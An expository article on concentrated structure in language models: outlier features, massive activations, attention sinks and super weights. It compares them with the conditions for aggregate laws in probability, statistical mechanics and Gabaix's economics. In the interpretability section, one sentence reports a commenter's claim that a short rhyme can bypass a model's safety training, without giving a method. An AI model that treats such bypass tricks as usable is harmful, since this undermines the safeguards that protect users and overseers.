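# Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks as concentrated structure in language models

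## What outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks are

Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks are three ways in which large values concentrate in a few parts of a trained transformer, the neural network behind current language models. An outlier feature is a coordinate of the model's internal vectors that is large for much of the text and in many layers. A massive activation is a single value about a thousand or more times larger than the typical value around it. An attention sink is a word or symbol that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. A related phenomenon is the super weight, a single learned number, among billions, whose removal ruins the model. Much of the early work came from engineers who wanted to compress models or run them on very long texts, and the literature has grown quickly since. *Attention Sink in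 Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks alone.

Simple laws about large collections, such as those of statistical physics, usually assume that each part is negligible on its own and depends only weakly on any other single part. In these language models, a few parts are not negligible. The question is whether their dominance breaks the assumption, and if so, for which laws and in what sense.

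### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector of numbers called its hidden state. Each coordinate of this vector is a channel. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion learned weights, has 4,096 channels.

The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the design of the Llama family, which later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely share. If $\mathbf{H}_i$ holds the hidden states of all tokens before block $i$, and $F_i$ is what the block computes, then

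$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i)).$$

Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the state at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. A large number that an early block adds to a channel therefore stays there until a later block adds a number of opposite sign.

RMSNorm rescales each token's vector $\mathbf{h}$, with $d$ channels, to a fixed length:

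$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}.$$

In practice a learned gain then multiplies each channel, but the next weight matrix can absorb this gain. When one channel is much larger than the rest, RMSNorm makes the others very small. If 4,096 channels all hold 0.2, each holds 1 after RMSNorm. If one of them instead holds 2,000, it comes out at about 64 and the others at about 0.006, so that channel dominates the block's input. RMSNorm acts only on the copy that enters the block, so the residual stream keeps its raw values, and values in the thousands can persist through many normalisation steps.

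The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses three learned matrices to turn a token's normalised state into a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{ij}$ between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax converts the scores into weights:

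$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights. The average includes only token $i$ and the tokens before it, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later ones. Every later token can therefore attend to the first. The weights are all positive and add up to one, so a head always has to attend to something.

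The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In the Llama design it computes

$$F(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h}) \odot (\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h})\big).$$

Two matrices each expand the vector, typically to three or four times its width. One result goes through SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The block then multiplies the two results entry by entry ($\odot$), and the down-projection $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ brings the product back to $d$ channels. Every super weight in the published lists is in a down-projection matrix.

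After the final layer the model turns each hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Perplexity measures how good these probabilities are. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

the exponential of the average prediction loss, and lower is better. A model that spread its bets evenly over 50 candidates at each step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 50. For LLaMA2-7B on WikiText, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, report 5.47.

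### Outlier features

The term "outlier features" comes from work on compression. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large models with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers. The usual method scales a whole matrix so that its largest entry becomes 127, then rounds every entry to a whole number. One extreme entry makes this rounding too coarse for much smaller entries. If the largest value is 60, a value of 0.2 scales to 0.42 and rounds to zero.

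Dettmers and colleagues found that the extreme entries were concentrated in a few channels. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, they counted about 150,000 of them in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all within six channels. They call a channel an outlier feature if it has values of magnitude 6.0 or more in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6.0 because 8-bit rounding stopped reducing quality once they kept every channel with values that large at higher precision. They chose the two percentages so that the rule would pick out exactly one channel in their smallest model, which has 125 million weights.

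Sun and colleagues apply nearly the same rule to the LLaMA2 models. They count a channel as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of the tokens, in over 90 of 100 test sequences. But the 6.0 threshold is absolute, and the scale of activations depends on where they are measured. Dettmers and colleagues measured the values that enter the weight matrices. In the Llama design, RMSNorm scales the inputs to the query, key and value matrices to a root-mean-square of one and then applies a gain. Sun and colleagues by default measure activations in the residual stream, which is not normalized this way, so counts of outlier features from different papers are hard to compare.

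### Massive activations

A massive activation is a single number, at one token and in one channel, whereas an outlier feature is a whole channel. Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state, which covers all the tokens of the input at one layer. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, the hidden state has about 40,000 values, with the following magnitudes (the last column is calculated from their figures and is approximate, since they give the median to one decimal place).

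| Position in the ranking | Magnitude | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2622.0 | 13,000 |
| 2nd | 1547.0 | 7,700 |
| 3rd | 802.0 | 4,000 |
| 4th | 477.3 | 2,400 |
| 5th | 156.9 | 800 |
| 10th | 45.7 | 230 |
| 100th | 10.6 | 50 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 5 |
| Top 10% | 0.6 | 3 |
| Median | 0.2 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations in this model. They lie in two channels, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues call their definition loose, and the fifth value is a borderline case because it exceeds 100 but falls somewhat short of 1,000 times the median.

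The largest values are so far above the rest that the exact cut-off hardly matters when deciding which values are negligible. Even if every value from the fifth down were as large as its place in the table permits, the top four of the 40,000 values would still make up more than 96% of the sum of squares. RMSNorm divides each token's values by their root mean square, so the large values distort only the two tokens that contain them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call such tokens spike tokens, and they call the channels with the large values spike channels.

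Other papers use different thresholds. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares each value with the mean magnitude instead of the median, again with a factor of 1,000. This test is stricter because the outliers themselves raise the mean.

### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They plotted the attention scores of LLaMA2-7B and saw that, beyond the first two layers, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token. The token's meaning had little to do with this. When they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the larger LLaMA2-13B still attended heavily to those positions.

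Their explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when its query matches nothing in the text. Training can easily lead the head to put the surplus attention on the opening tokens, because every later token can attend to them. This plausibly explains why sinks appear at the start of a text, but it does not settle what a model gains from them, which later work disputes.

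Counting attention sinks requires a threshold. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) calculate, for each head, the average attention that all positions in a text give to the first token, and they say that a head has a sink if this average exceeds 0.3. A model's sink ratio is the share of its heads that have a sink. On natural text of 64 tokens, the ratio for LLaMA2-7B was 92.47%. A head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07 at that length, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no principle singles out 0.3. They chose it because it is strict and makes the result less dependent on text length.

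An and colleagues use a different rule, which Su and colleagues adopt in their survey. A token counts as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds 1,000 times the average total. The attention weights that each token assigns sum to one, so the average total is always one, and a sink must receive a total of more than 1,000. This is impossible in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the rule requires an average weight of about 0.24, close to the threshold of Gu and colleagues, but in a text of 32,000 tokens, an average of about 0.03 is enough. The two definitions therefore roughly agree only at lengths of a few thousand tokens.

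Su and colleagues also require a sink token to carry little information, a condition that the thresholds leave out. If a head attends strongly to a relevant word, the high attention alone does not make that word a sink.

### Super weights

A super weight is a fixed part of the model, unlike the other three phenomena, which concern values the model computes afresh for each text. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define it as a single weight that, when set to zero, leaves the model unable to produce sensible text.

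Testing billions of weights one at a time would be hopeless, so Yu and colleagues search indirectly. They run one prompt through the model and record, layer by layer, the largest value that enters each down-projection matrix and the largest value that leaves it. In most layers both are unremarkable. Where both spike in the same layer, a single product dominates the output,

$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik}\,W_{jk},$$

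where $X_{ik}$ is the extreme input at token $i$, $Y_{ij}$ the extreme output, and $W_{jk}$ the weight that connects them. The positions of the two spikes give the row $j$ and column $k$ of the weight. They zero it, run the prompt again, and repeat until the largest activations have mostly gone. In the first-generation Llama-7B this leads to one weight in layer 2, at row 3968 and column 7003. Most of the models they examined have three super weights or fewer, and none has more than six. Nearly all lie in early layers, although their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, an open research model.

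Super weights cannot be identified by size. The one in Llama-7B is smaller than some weights that can be removed with little effect on the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed this in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the weights at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published severely damaged all five models in which they tried it, while zeroing weights chosen only for their magnitude had no measurable effect in five other models. To check whether a single prompt is enough to find the right positions, they also ran 1,000 text samples through the smaller OLMo-1B. The same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time, which supports the claim that the positions depend on the model and not on the prompt. The number of super weights remains somewhat uncertain, since Yu and colleagues list only two for a version of that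 model.

### Which of these coincide

Super weights, massive activations and attention sinks often occur in the same places. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in channel 2533 of LLaMA2-7B and channel 4743 of LLaMA2-13B, the same channels that each model's super weight writes into. An and colleagues found 95% agreement between the tokens that hold extreme activations and those that receive extreme attention. Researchers use tracing experiments to study how the weight produces the activation and how the activation produces the sink. The overlap alone does not show that either massive activations or sinks need the other, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the two occur together largely because of the model's normalisation design.

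Using the rule given above, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a channel that holds massive activations. The definitions largely explain this result. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a channel must be large at about 246 tokens to pass the 6% test, but the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B occur at only two, too few to qualify a channel by themselves. A channel could still have been moderately large at many tokens and enormous at one or two. The measurement rules this out for two models of one family, at one threshold.

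The difference matters for any argument that some parts are negligible. An outlier feature makes a channel unusual across much of the text, while a massive activation makes it unusual at one or two tokens and leaves it ordinary nearly everywhere else. An equally weighted average over tokens would reflect outlier features but barely reflect massive activations.

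## When many parts give a simple aggregate law

Whether a part is negligible depends on the sum it belongs to. The pressure of a gas is the sum of small pushes from a vast number of molecules, and a physicist can predict it without knowing what any one molecule does. Probability theory and statistical mechanics both give conditions under which such predictions work. The conditions differ in detail, but two recur. Each part's share of the total variation must shrink toward zero as the number of parts grows, and the parts must not be strongly correlated.

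### Independent parts

Take $n$ independent quantities, each with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum has mean $n\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Relative to the mean, its fluctuations are

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{n\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, a hundred parts leave relative fluctuations of 10%, and a million parts leave 0.1%. As $n$ grows, the average of the parts settles on $\mu$, which is the law of large numbers. The central limit theorem describes the shape of the fluctuations. The sum, minus its mean and divided by its standard deviation, approaches a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the parts, as long as their variance is finite. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick explain that the normal distribution is so common because the microscopic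 contributions to a large-scale fluctuation are often independent enough for the theorem to apply.

The Lindeberg-Feller theorem extends this to independent parts of different sizes. Petrov, in *Lindeberg-Feller theorem*, an encyclopedia article, gives the exact statement. Let the parts $X_j$ have mean zero and variances $\sigma_j^2$, and let $B_n^2$ be the sum of the first $n$ variances. Lindeberg's condition is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$

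$$\frac{1}{B_n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[X_j^2\,\mathbf{1}\{|X_j| \ge \varepsilon B_n\}\big] \to 0.$$

In words, values big enough to show up on the scale of the whole sum must contribute a vanishing share of the variance. Lindeberg proved in 1922 that this guarantees a normal limit. Feller proved in 1935 that the condition is also necessary, provided that no single part keeps a fixed share of the variance:

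$$\max_{j \le n} \frac{\sigma_j^2}{B_n^2} \to 0.$$

Vanishing shares of the variance do not by themselves guarantee a normal limit. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology give a family of counterexamples. In one member of that family, $X_n$ equals $n$ or $-n$ with probability $1/(4n^2)$ each, and zero otherwise. Every part has a variance of 1/2, so the shares are equal. But the expected number of non-zero parts in the infinite sequence is $\pi^2/12$, or about 0.8. The sum consists of a few huge values or none at all, and it has no normal limit. Massive activations are similarly rare, and a table of variances by channel would not show whether a channel varies a little everywhere or enormously at one token.

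If one part keeps a fixed share of the variance, say half, adding more parts never averages it out. The sum can still look normal if that part is itself normally distributed, so a normal-looking total is weak evidence that every part is negligible.

### Weakly coupled parts

Molecules collide, and the channels of a transformer feed into one another, so strict independence is too much to ask. Even slight dependence matters if all the parts share it. Suppose that every pair among $n$ parts has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

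$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.01, the average of a million parts fluctuates about as much as the average of 100 independent ones.

Aleksandr Khinchin, a Soviet mathematician, worked out how physics avoids this problem in *Mathematical Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, which came out in Russian in 1943 and in English in 1949. His question was when the average of a quantity over time equals its average over all the states with the same energy. He did not try to answer it for every conceivable quantity. He considered systems with a very large number $N$ of components, and only what he called sum functions,

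$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(q_i, p_i),$$

where $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the position and momentum of component $i$. Kinetic energy and pressure are of this kind. *About the role of chaos and coarse graining in Statistical Mechanics* (2014) gives the theorem with its assumptions in the open: the components do not interact, and each $f_i$ is of order one, so no single term grows with the system.

The fixed total energy makes the components slightly dependent, since one can gain energy only if others lose it. But as *How and why does statistical mechanics work* (2011) explains, Khinchin showed that these correlations are very small when $N$ is large. The mean of $f$ then grows like $N$ and its standard deviation like $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, as for independent parts.

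A short further step extends the argument to time averages. Their typical relative distance from the overall average is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$, so by Markov's inequality the probability that this distance exceeds a multiple of $N^{-1/4}$ is at most of order $N^{-1/4}$. *Statistical Features of High-Dimensional Hamiltonian Systems* (2021) describes the result as ergodicity if rare exceptions are allowed. Up to a constant, the bound is about one in 100,000 for $10^{20}$ molecules. It is one in eight for 4,096 components, the number of channels in LLaMA2-7B, so the theorem guarantees very little for a system as small as a transformer.

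The obvious weak point is the assumption that the components do not interact. Khinchin knew this and argued that interactions contribute little to most averages. Mazur and van der Linden later extended the theorem to particles with short-range forces, and *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) concludes that such a system behaves as if it consisted of many non-interacting components. Chaotic motion is not required either, because the result depends on the large number of components. *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics* (2026) finds good agreement between time averages and equilibrium predictions even without chaos.

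The restriction to sum functions is harder to remove. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) lists among the approach's problems its reliance on the claim that all relevant quantities are sum functions. In a transformer, the squared length of a hidden state is a sum over channels, and the logarithm of perplexity is an average over tokens. But the loss at one token is not a sum with one term for each channel or weight, so Khinchin's theorem does not imply that removing one channel or weight will barely change it.

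Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, described a looser condition in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if its parts form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours, but across the building only over days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently. In the long run it responds to the other rooms only through aggregates such as their average temperature, so one number per room is enough to describe how the building behaves. A boiler with a pipe to every cubicle would make this description fail because it acts directly on every room at once, although adding the boiler's temperature as a variable might fix it.

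Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, approaches the same issue by counting interactions. If any subset of $N$ components can interact, there are about $2^N$ possible interactions, each with its own strength to measure. For 100 components, that is about $10^{30}$ interactions, compared with 4,950 if only pairs interact and about 100 if only neighbours on a line do. Roberts argues that physical theories are simple because interactions in nature are sparse and local.

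Transformers are not local, since every later token can attend to the first and every block reads all the channels. Simple laws can still hold, as they do in a mean-field limit, where every part acts on every other. But each individual effect must then shrink as the number of parts grows. A channel or token that strongly affects all the others, however large the model, would violate this requirement.

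### An economy with a few large firms

A well-studied failure of averaging comes from economics. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, asks why national output fluctuates by about 1% a year when it is the sum of the output of millions of firms. In his simplest model, firm $i$ produces $S_i$, total output is $Y$, and the growth rates of the firms are uncorrelated, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation of total growth is then

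$$\sigma_{\text{GDP}} = \sigma h, \qquad h = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{S_i}{Y}\right)^2}.$$

The quantity $h$ is the square root of the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of how concentrated an industry is. If all firms are the same size, $h = 1/\sqrt{N}$. Gabaix estimates that the growth of a large American firm has a standard deviation of 12% a year. With a million equal firms, total output would fluctuate by 0.012%, roughly a hundredth of the observed amount. Economists therefore usually look for shocks that hit all firms at once.

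But firms are very unequal. From the sales of American firms in 2008, Gabaix calculates $h = 5.3\%$, the value for an economy of about 360 equal firms. This predicts fluctuations of 0.63% in productivity. He multiplies by 2.6 to allow for how labour and capital respond, which gives 1.7% for output. The multiplier is the average of three textbook models whose values run from 1.5 to 4.5, so the prediction could be between about 1% and 3%. Even so, the order of magnitude is right, whereas assuming equal firms gives a prediction a hundred times too small.

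He also derives how fast the fluctuations shrink as the number of firms $N$ grows, if the share of firms larger than $x$ falls off as $x^{-\zeta}$. For $\zeta$ of 2 or more, they shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$. For $\zeta$ between 1 and 2, the rate is $N^{-(1-1/\zeta)}$, and for $\zeta = 1$, which is close to the value for American firms, it is only $1/\ln N$. An increase from a million firms to a hundred million would cut fluctuations by 90% at the first rate and by 25% at the last.

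Even in the last case, the fluctuations vanish as $N$ grows, although heavy tails break both the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate and the normal shape. The fluctuations shrink only as $1/\ln N$, so this convergence is of little practical use at any realistic $N$. They would persist only if a firm kept a fixed share of output as $N$ grew.

Gabaix's remedy is to treat the largest parts individually. For each year he takes the 100 largest American firms, subtracts their average growth from each firm's growth, and adds up the differences, weighted by each firm's sales relative to national output. This sum accounts for about a third of the variation in output growth. He calls the evidence tentative because a large firm may be reacting to the economy instead of driving it, and because subtracting the average removes only the common shocks that affect the firms equally.

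Correlation between the parts also affects the variance of the aggregate. The growth rates of the 100 largest firms have an average correlation of 0.023. By the formula above, in an equally weighted average of 100 such firms, this correlation would contribute more than twice as much variance as the firms' independent movements, though Gabaix treats it as small and it is small for a single pair.

Another of his examples shows why the rest of the economy remains easy to describe. Suppose one firm makes half of all output, a million tiny firms make the other half, and each firm's growth rate has a standard deviation of 10%. In some year total output grows by 3%, the large firm grows by 6%, and the 99 largest of the small firms grow by about zero on average. A 3% shock common to all firms could explain the total only if those 99 firms had, by chance, done 3 points worse than expected on average.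 This is very unlikely, because the average of 99 independent shocks has a standard deviation of about 1%. The small firms follow the law of large numbers closely enough that their average shows the growth came from the large firm.

### Counting the entries that matter

The same arithmetic measures concentration in a hidden state. For a vector with channels $x_1, \dots, x_d$, the participation ratio is

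$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i x_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i x_i^4}.$$

If $k$ channels have equal magnitude and the others are zero, it equals $k$, so it gives the effective number of channels that carry the vector's length. It is also the inverse of a sum of squared shares, like $1/h^2$ in Gabaix's model, with each channel's share of the squared length in place of a firm's share of output. Kurtosis contains the same information:

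$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\big)^2} = \frac{d}{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

Consider a hidden state with 4,096 channels, in which one entry is 2557, another is −1507, and the remaining 4,094 have magnitude 0.5. The two large entries are similar to those that Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B, and the 0.5 is an assumption. The squares add up to about 8.81 million, of which the small entries contribute only 1,024. The fourth powers add up to about $4.79 \times 10^{13}$. The participation ratio is therefore

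$$\frac{(8.81 \times 10^6)^2}{4.79 \times 10^{13}} \approx 1.6,$$

and the kurtosis is about 2,500. The assumed value hardly matters: with 5 in place of 0.5, the participation ratio rises only to about 1.7. If the entries instead followed a normal distribution with mean zero, the kurtosis would be about 3 and the participation ratio about 1,365.

The vector has fewer than two effective channels by this measure. But the measure depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the vector can give a much higher participation ratio. The ratio also describes only one vector at one moment. It is calculated from the sizes of the values, whereas Gabaix's shares enter a formula for variance, and a value can be very large without varying.

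### Aggregate laws for neural networks

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks will have a theory much like those of physics. They call it learning mechanics. In their view, the quantities in deep learning that follow laws most closely are typically aggregates over many weights and samples. Their leading example is the neural scaling law. Within one family of architectures, the loss of the trained model falls as a power of the computation, the data and the number of weights, and the relation has no term for any individual channel or weight.

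They also rely on infinite-size limits. As the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity, a probability distribution can often describe the behaviour of the whole population, and what any one neuron does no longer matters. Limits with heavy-tailed weights are a separate branch of the theory. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to such infinite models. Simon, Kunin and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that no one has yet made it precise or proved it. They say that a general benefit from finite size that no other method could provide would refute it. Massive activations would count against the hypothesis only if they disappeared in the infinite limit and gave finite models something that an infinite model could not obtain.

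Their claim is more modest than the paper's title. They concede that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, that no theory reliably predicts the exponents of the scaling laws, and that learning mechanics will break down in many special cases. They also use "aggregate" more broadly than Khinchin did. One of their main examples is sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, so the distance grows once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. During full-batch training, the sharpness of typical networks rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. This simple law describes a single extreme direction, not an average over many negligible parts, so a quantity dominated by a few components can still follow a simple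 law.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, caution that the parts in physics are identical or nearly so, whereas training adjusts every component of a language model individually. They still think a trained system can have aggregate properties that make its details irrelevant, but they want evidence about the underlying mechanism as well as the aggregate.

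Mechanistic interpretability supplies evidence of this second kind. It explains a network component by component, in terms of features (meaning directions in the hidden state that represent something meaningful, not outlier features) and the circuits that connect them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues compare it to biology and their own project to physics, and expect the two approaches to help each other. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, makes the same comparison but favours the physics approach, partly because the component approach can produce millions of features that someone must interpret. A commenter replied that a short rhyme can bypass a model's safety training, and that such a failure cannot be detected from an explanation that averages millions of parameters into one variable.

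That objection is about rare, local events. Attention sinks and super weights affect how models process ordinary text, so they pose a different problem for the aggregate approach. They may pose a smaller problem for the component approach, because there are so few of them to list. Gabaix's treatment of large firms suggests a compromise, which is to describe a handful of components individually and the rest in aggregate.

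Simon, Kunin and colleagues do not present outlier features, massive activations or attention sinks as either support for their case or a problem for it. The argument that these components break the condition for simple laws has to combine premises from separate sources. The first premise, from probability theory and Gabaix, is that aggregate laws need many negligible parts. The second is that a few parts of a language model are far from negligible, and many of the measurements behind it come from papers on compressing language models, such as those by Dettmers and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. The conclusion that aggregate laws should therefore fail follows only if "negligible" means the same thing in both premises, and the measurements concern several different things.

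### What "dominance" can mean

A component can dominate in at least four senses, and each threatens a different assumption.

| Sense of dominance | How to measure it | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Large magnitude | Size relative to the other parts, or the participation ratio | Sums of squares, and anything that depends on the vector's length |
| Large effect when removed | Change in the output or the loss after ablation | The idea that the system would be much the same without any one part |
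| Strong coupling | Change in the other parts when this one changes | Near-independence, near-decomposability and mean-field limits |
| Unpredictability | Variance across texts or training runs | The averaging-out of fluctuations, and their normal shape |

Lindeberg's condition and Gabaix's formula both depend on how much the parts vary. In Gabaix's model, a firm contributes to aggregate volatility through its share of output multiplied by its own volatility, so a giant firm with perfectly steady growth contributes nothing. Similarly, if the entry of 2557 had that value for every text, it would make up about three quarters of the vector's squared length but none of its variance, and a theory could include it as a constant. A participation ratio of 1.6 does not show whether real massive activations are that steady, so this would have to be measured.

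The size of a weight or activation also doesn't always predict the effect of removing it. Super weights, for instance, need not be the largest weights, and removing a large value would do little if no later block used the channel it was in.

The example vector also shows how RMSNorm couples channels. With both large entries present, an entry of 0.5 is normalized to about 0.011. Setting the entry of 2557 to zero roughly doubles the output for every small entry, even though those entries themselves haven't changed. A constant value can therefore be strongly coupled to all the others. Its dominance is compatible with perfect predictability while the value stays in place, but it matters once someone removes or changes the value.

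A law can also fail for one quantity and hold for another in the same system. In the example, the median magnitude is 0.5 with or without the two large entries, while the root mean square is 46 with them and 0.5 without. Similarly, a fixed model's average loss over a long text has thousands of terms, one for each token, and a spike token adds only one. That average can stabilize as the text gets longer, as the law of large numbers predicts for weakly dependent terms. But all the terms depend on the same weights, so zeroing a super weight can raise most of them at once. A model's collapse after such a deletion doesn't contradict scaling laws, which describe how intact models differ from one another, but it does contradict the stronger claim that no individual weight matters.

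## Measurements in trained models: where the large values sit

The first detailed measurements came from BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which are encoders, language models that read a whole passage at once and fill in hidden words. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that a few channels in each model consistently held the largest or smallest value of the hidden state. They linked these channels to positional embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each token's position in the text. When they trained RoBERTa-base from scratch without positional embeddings, the outliers disappeared.

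Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, proposed a link between outlier channels and token frequency. They ran WikiText through BERT-base, which has two outlier channels, 308 and 381. In each layer, they correlated the size of the value in each channel with how often the token occurs in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for randomly chosen channels. It peaked in the middle layers for channel 381 and in the early layers for channel 308.

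Position and frequency are hard to separate in BERT because every input starts and ends with special marker tokens, which are both fixed in place and extremely common. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the measurement without the markers and saw the same trend, so the markers alone don't explain it. This is still only a correlation. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence of a cause, at least for RoBERTa-base, because they changed one thing and retrained the model.

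Puccetti and colleagues also examined a BERT-base model that another group had trained from a different random start. Its outliers were in channels 218 and 674 in every saved checkpoint. The architecture therefore doesn't determine which channels become outliers, so a general theory could at best predict how many there will be.

They counted a large channel as an outlier only if disabling it did at least five times the usual damage to accuracy, so we cannot use their list to judge how often large channels matter.

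### Outlier features and model size

Dettmers and colleagues applied the rule described earlier to models with up to 13 billion weights to see how outlier features spread as models grow. They found what they called a phase shift between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, where the share of layers affected rose from about 65% to 100% and the share of token positions affected rose from about 35% to 75%.

When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same shares against perplexity instead of the number of weights, the jump became a smooth rise. The model with 6 billion weights, GPT-J, also came from a different developer than the one with 6.7 billion, so the two differ in more than size. The number of outlier channels rose steadily as perplexity fell, but not steadily with the number of weights. Outlier features seem to be more closely related to how well a model predicts text than to its size.

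None of these models had more than seven outlier channels. As the networks widened, the outliers became a smaller fraction of all channels but affected more of the layers and tokens. This trend makes the conditions behind aggregate laws less likely to hold. These measurements do not show whether it continues far beyond 13 billion weights.

### Which tokens carry massive activations

The basic survey of massive activations is still by Sun and colleagues, who ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through a range of models. In every model, the massive activations appeared in a few fixed channels. The tokens at which they appeared varied between models, and Sun and colleagues used this to sort the models into three groups.

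| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The three sizes of LLaMA2 fall into three different groups, so neither model family nor design determines which tokens carry massive activations. Token identity doesn't fully determine it either. In LLaMA2-70B, a number such as "2" carries a massive activation only in certain contexts, such as dates. In Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations occur mostly on tokens near the beginning of a long text, and the largest value, 7,100, is about 24,000 times the median.

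Attention sinks also tend to fall on uninformative tokens in other kinds of transformer. The survey by Su and colleagues lists separator markers in BERT and background patches in image models as examples.

Massive activations tend to appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they arise in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and in LLaMA2-13B they arise in layer 4. An and colleagues found that the values entering the down-projection in LLaMA2-7B's feed-forward blocks are extreme in only a few early and late layers, although the hidden state stays extreme throughout the middle layers. This is to be expected, because the residual stream carries values forward from layer to layer.

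### How constant the values are

Sun and colleagues also measured how massive activations vary over their 100 sequences and concluded that they are close to constants. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude. In LLaMA2-13B, the figure is about 1%. By contrast, a value near the median in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

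The values in these two channels are close to constant relative to their own size, but Lindeberg's condition concerns each part's share of the total variance. Their standard deviations, 141 and 83, give a summed variance of about 26,800. If each of the other 4,094 channels has a standard deviation of 0.6, the largest that Sun and colleagues report for an ordinary position in this model, those channels together add about 1,500. On this rough estimate, the two channels account for about 95% of the variance of the first token's hidden state across texts.

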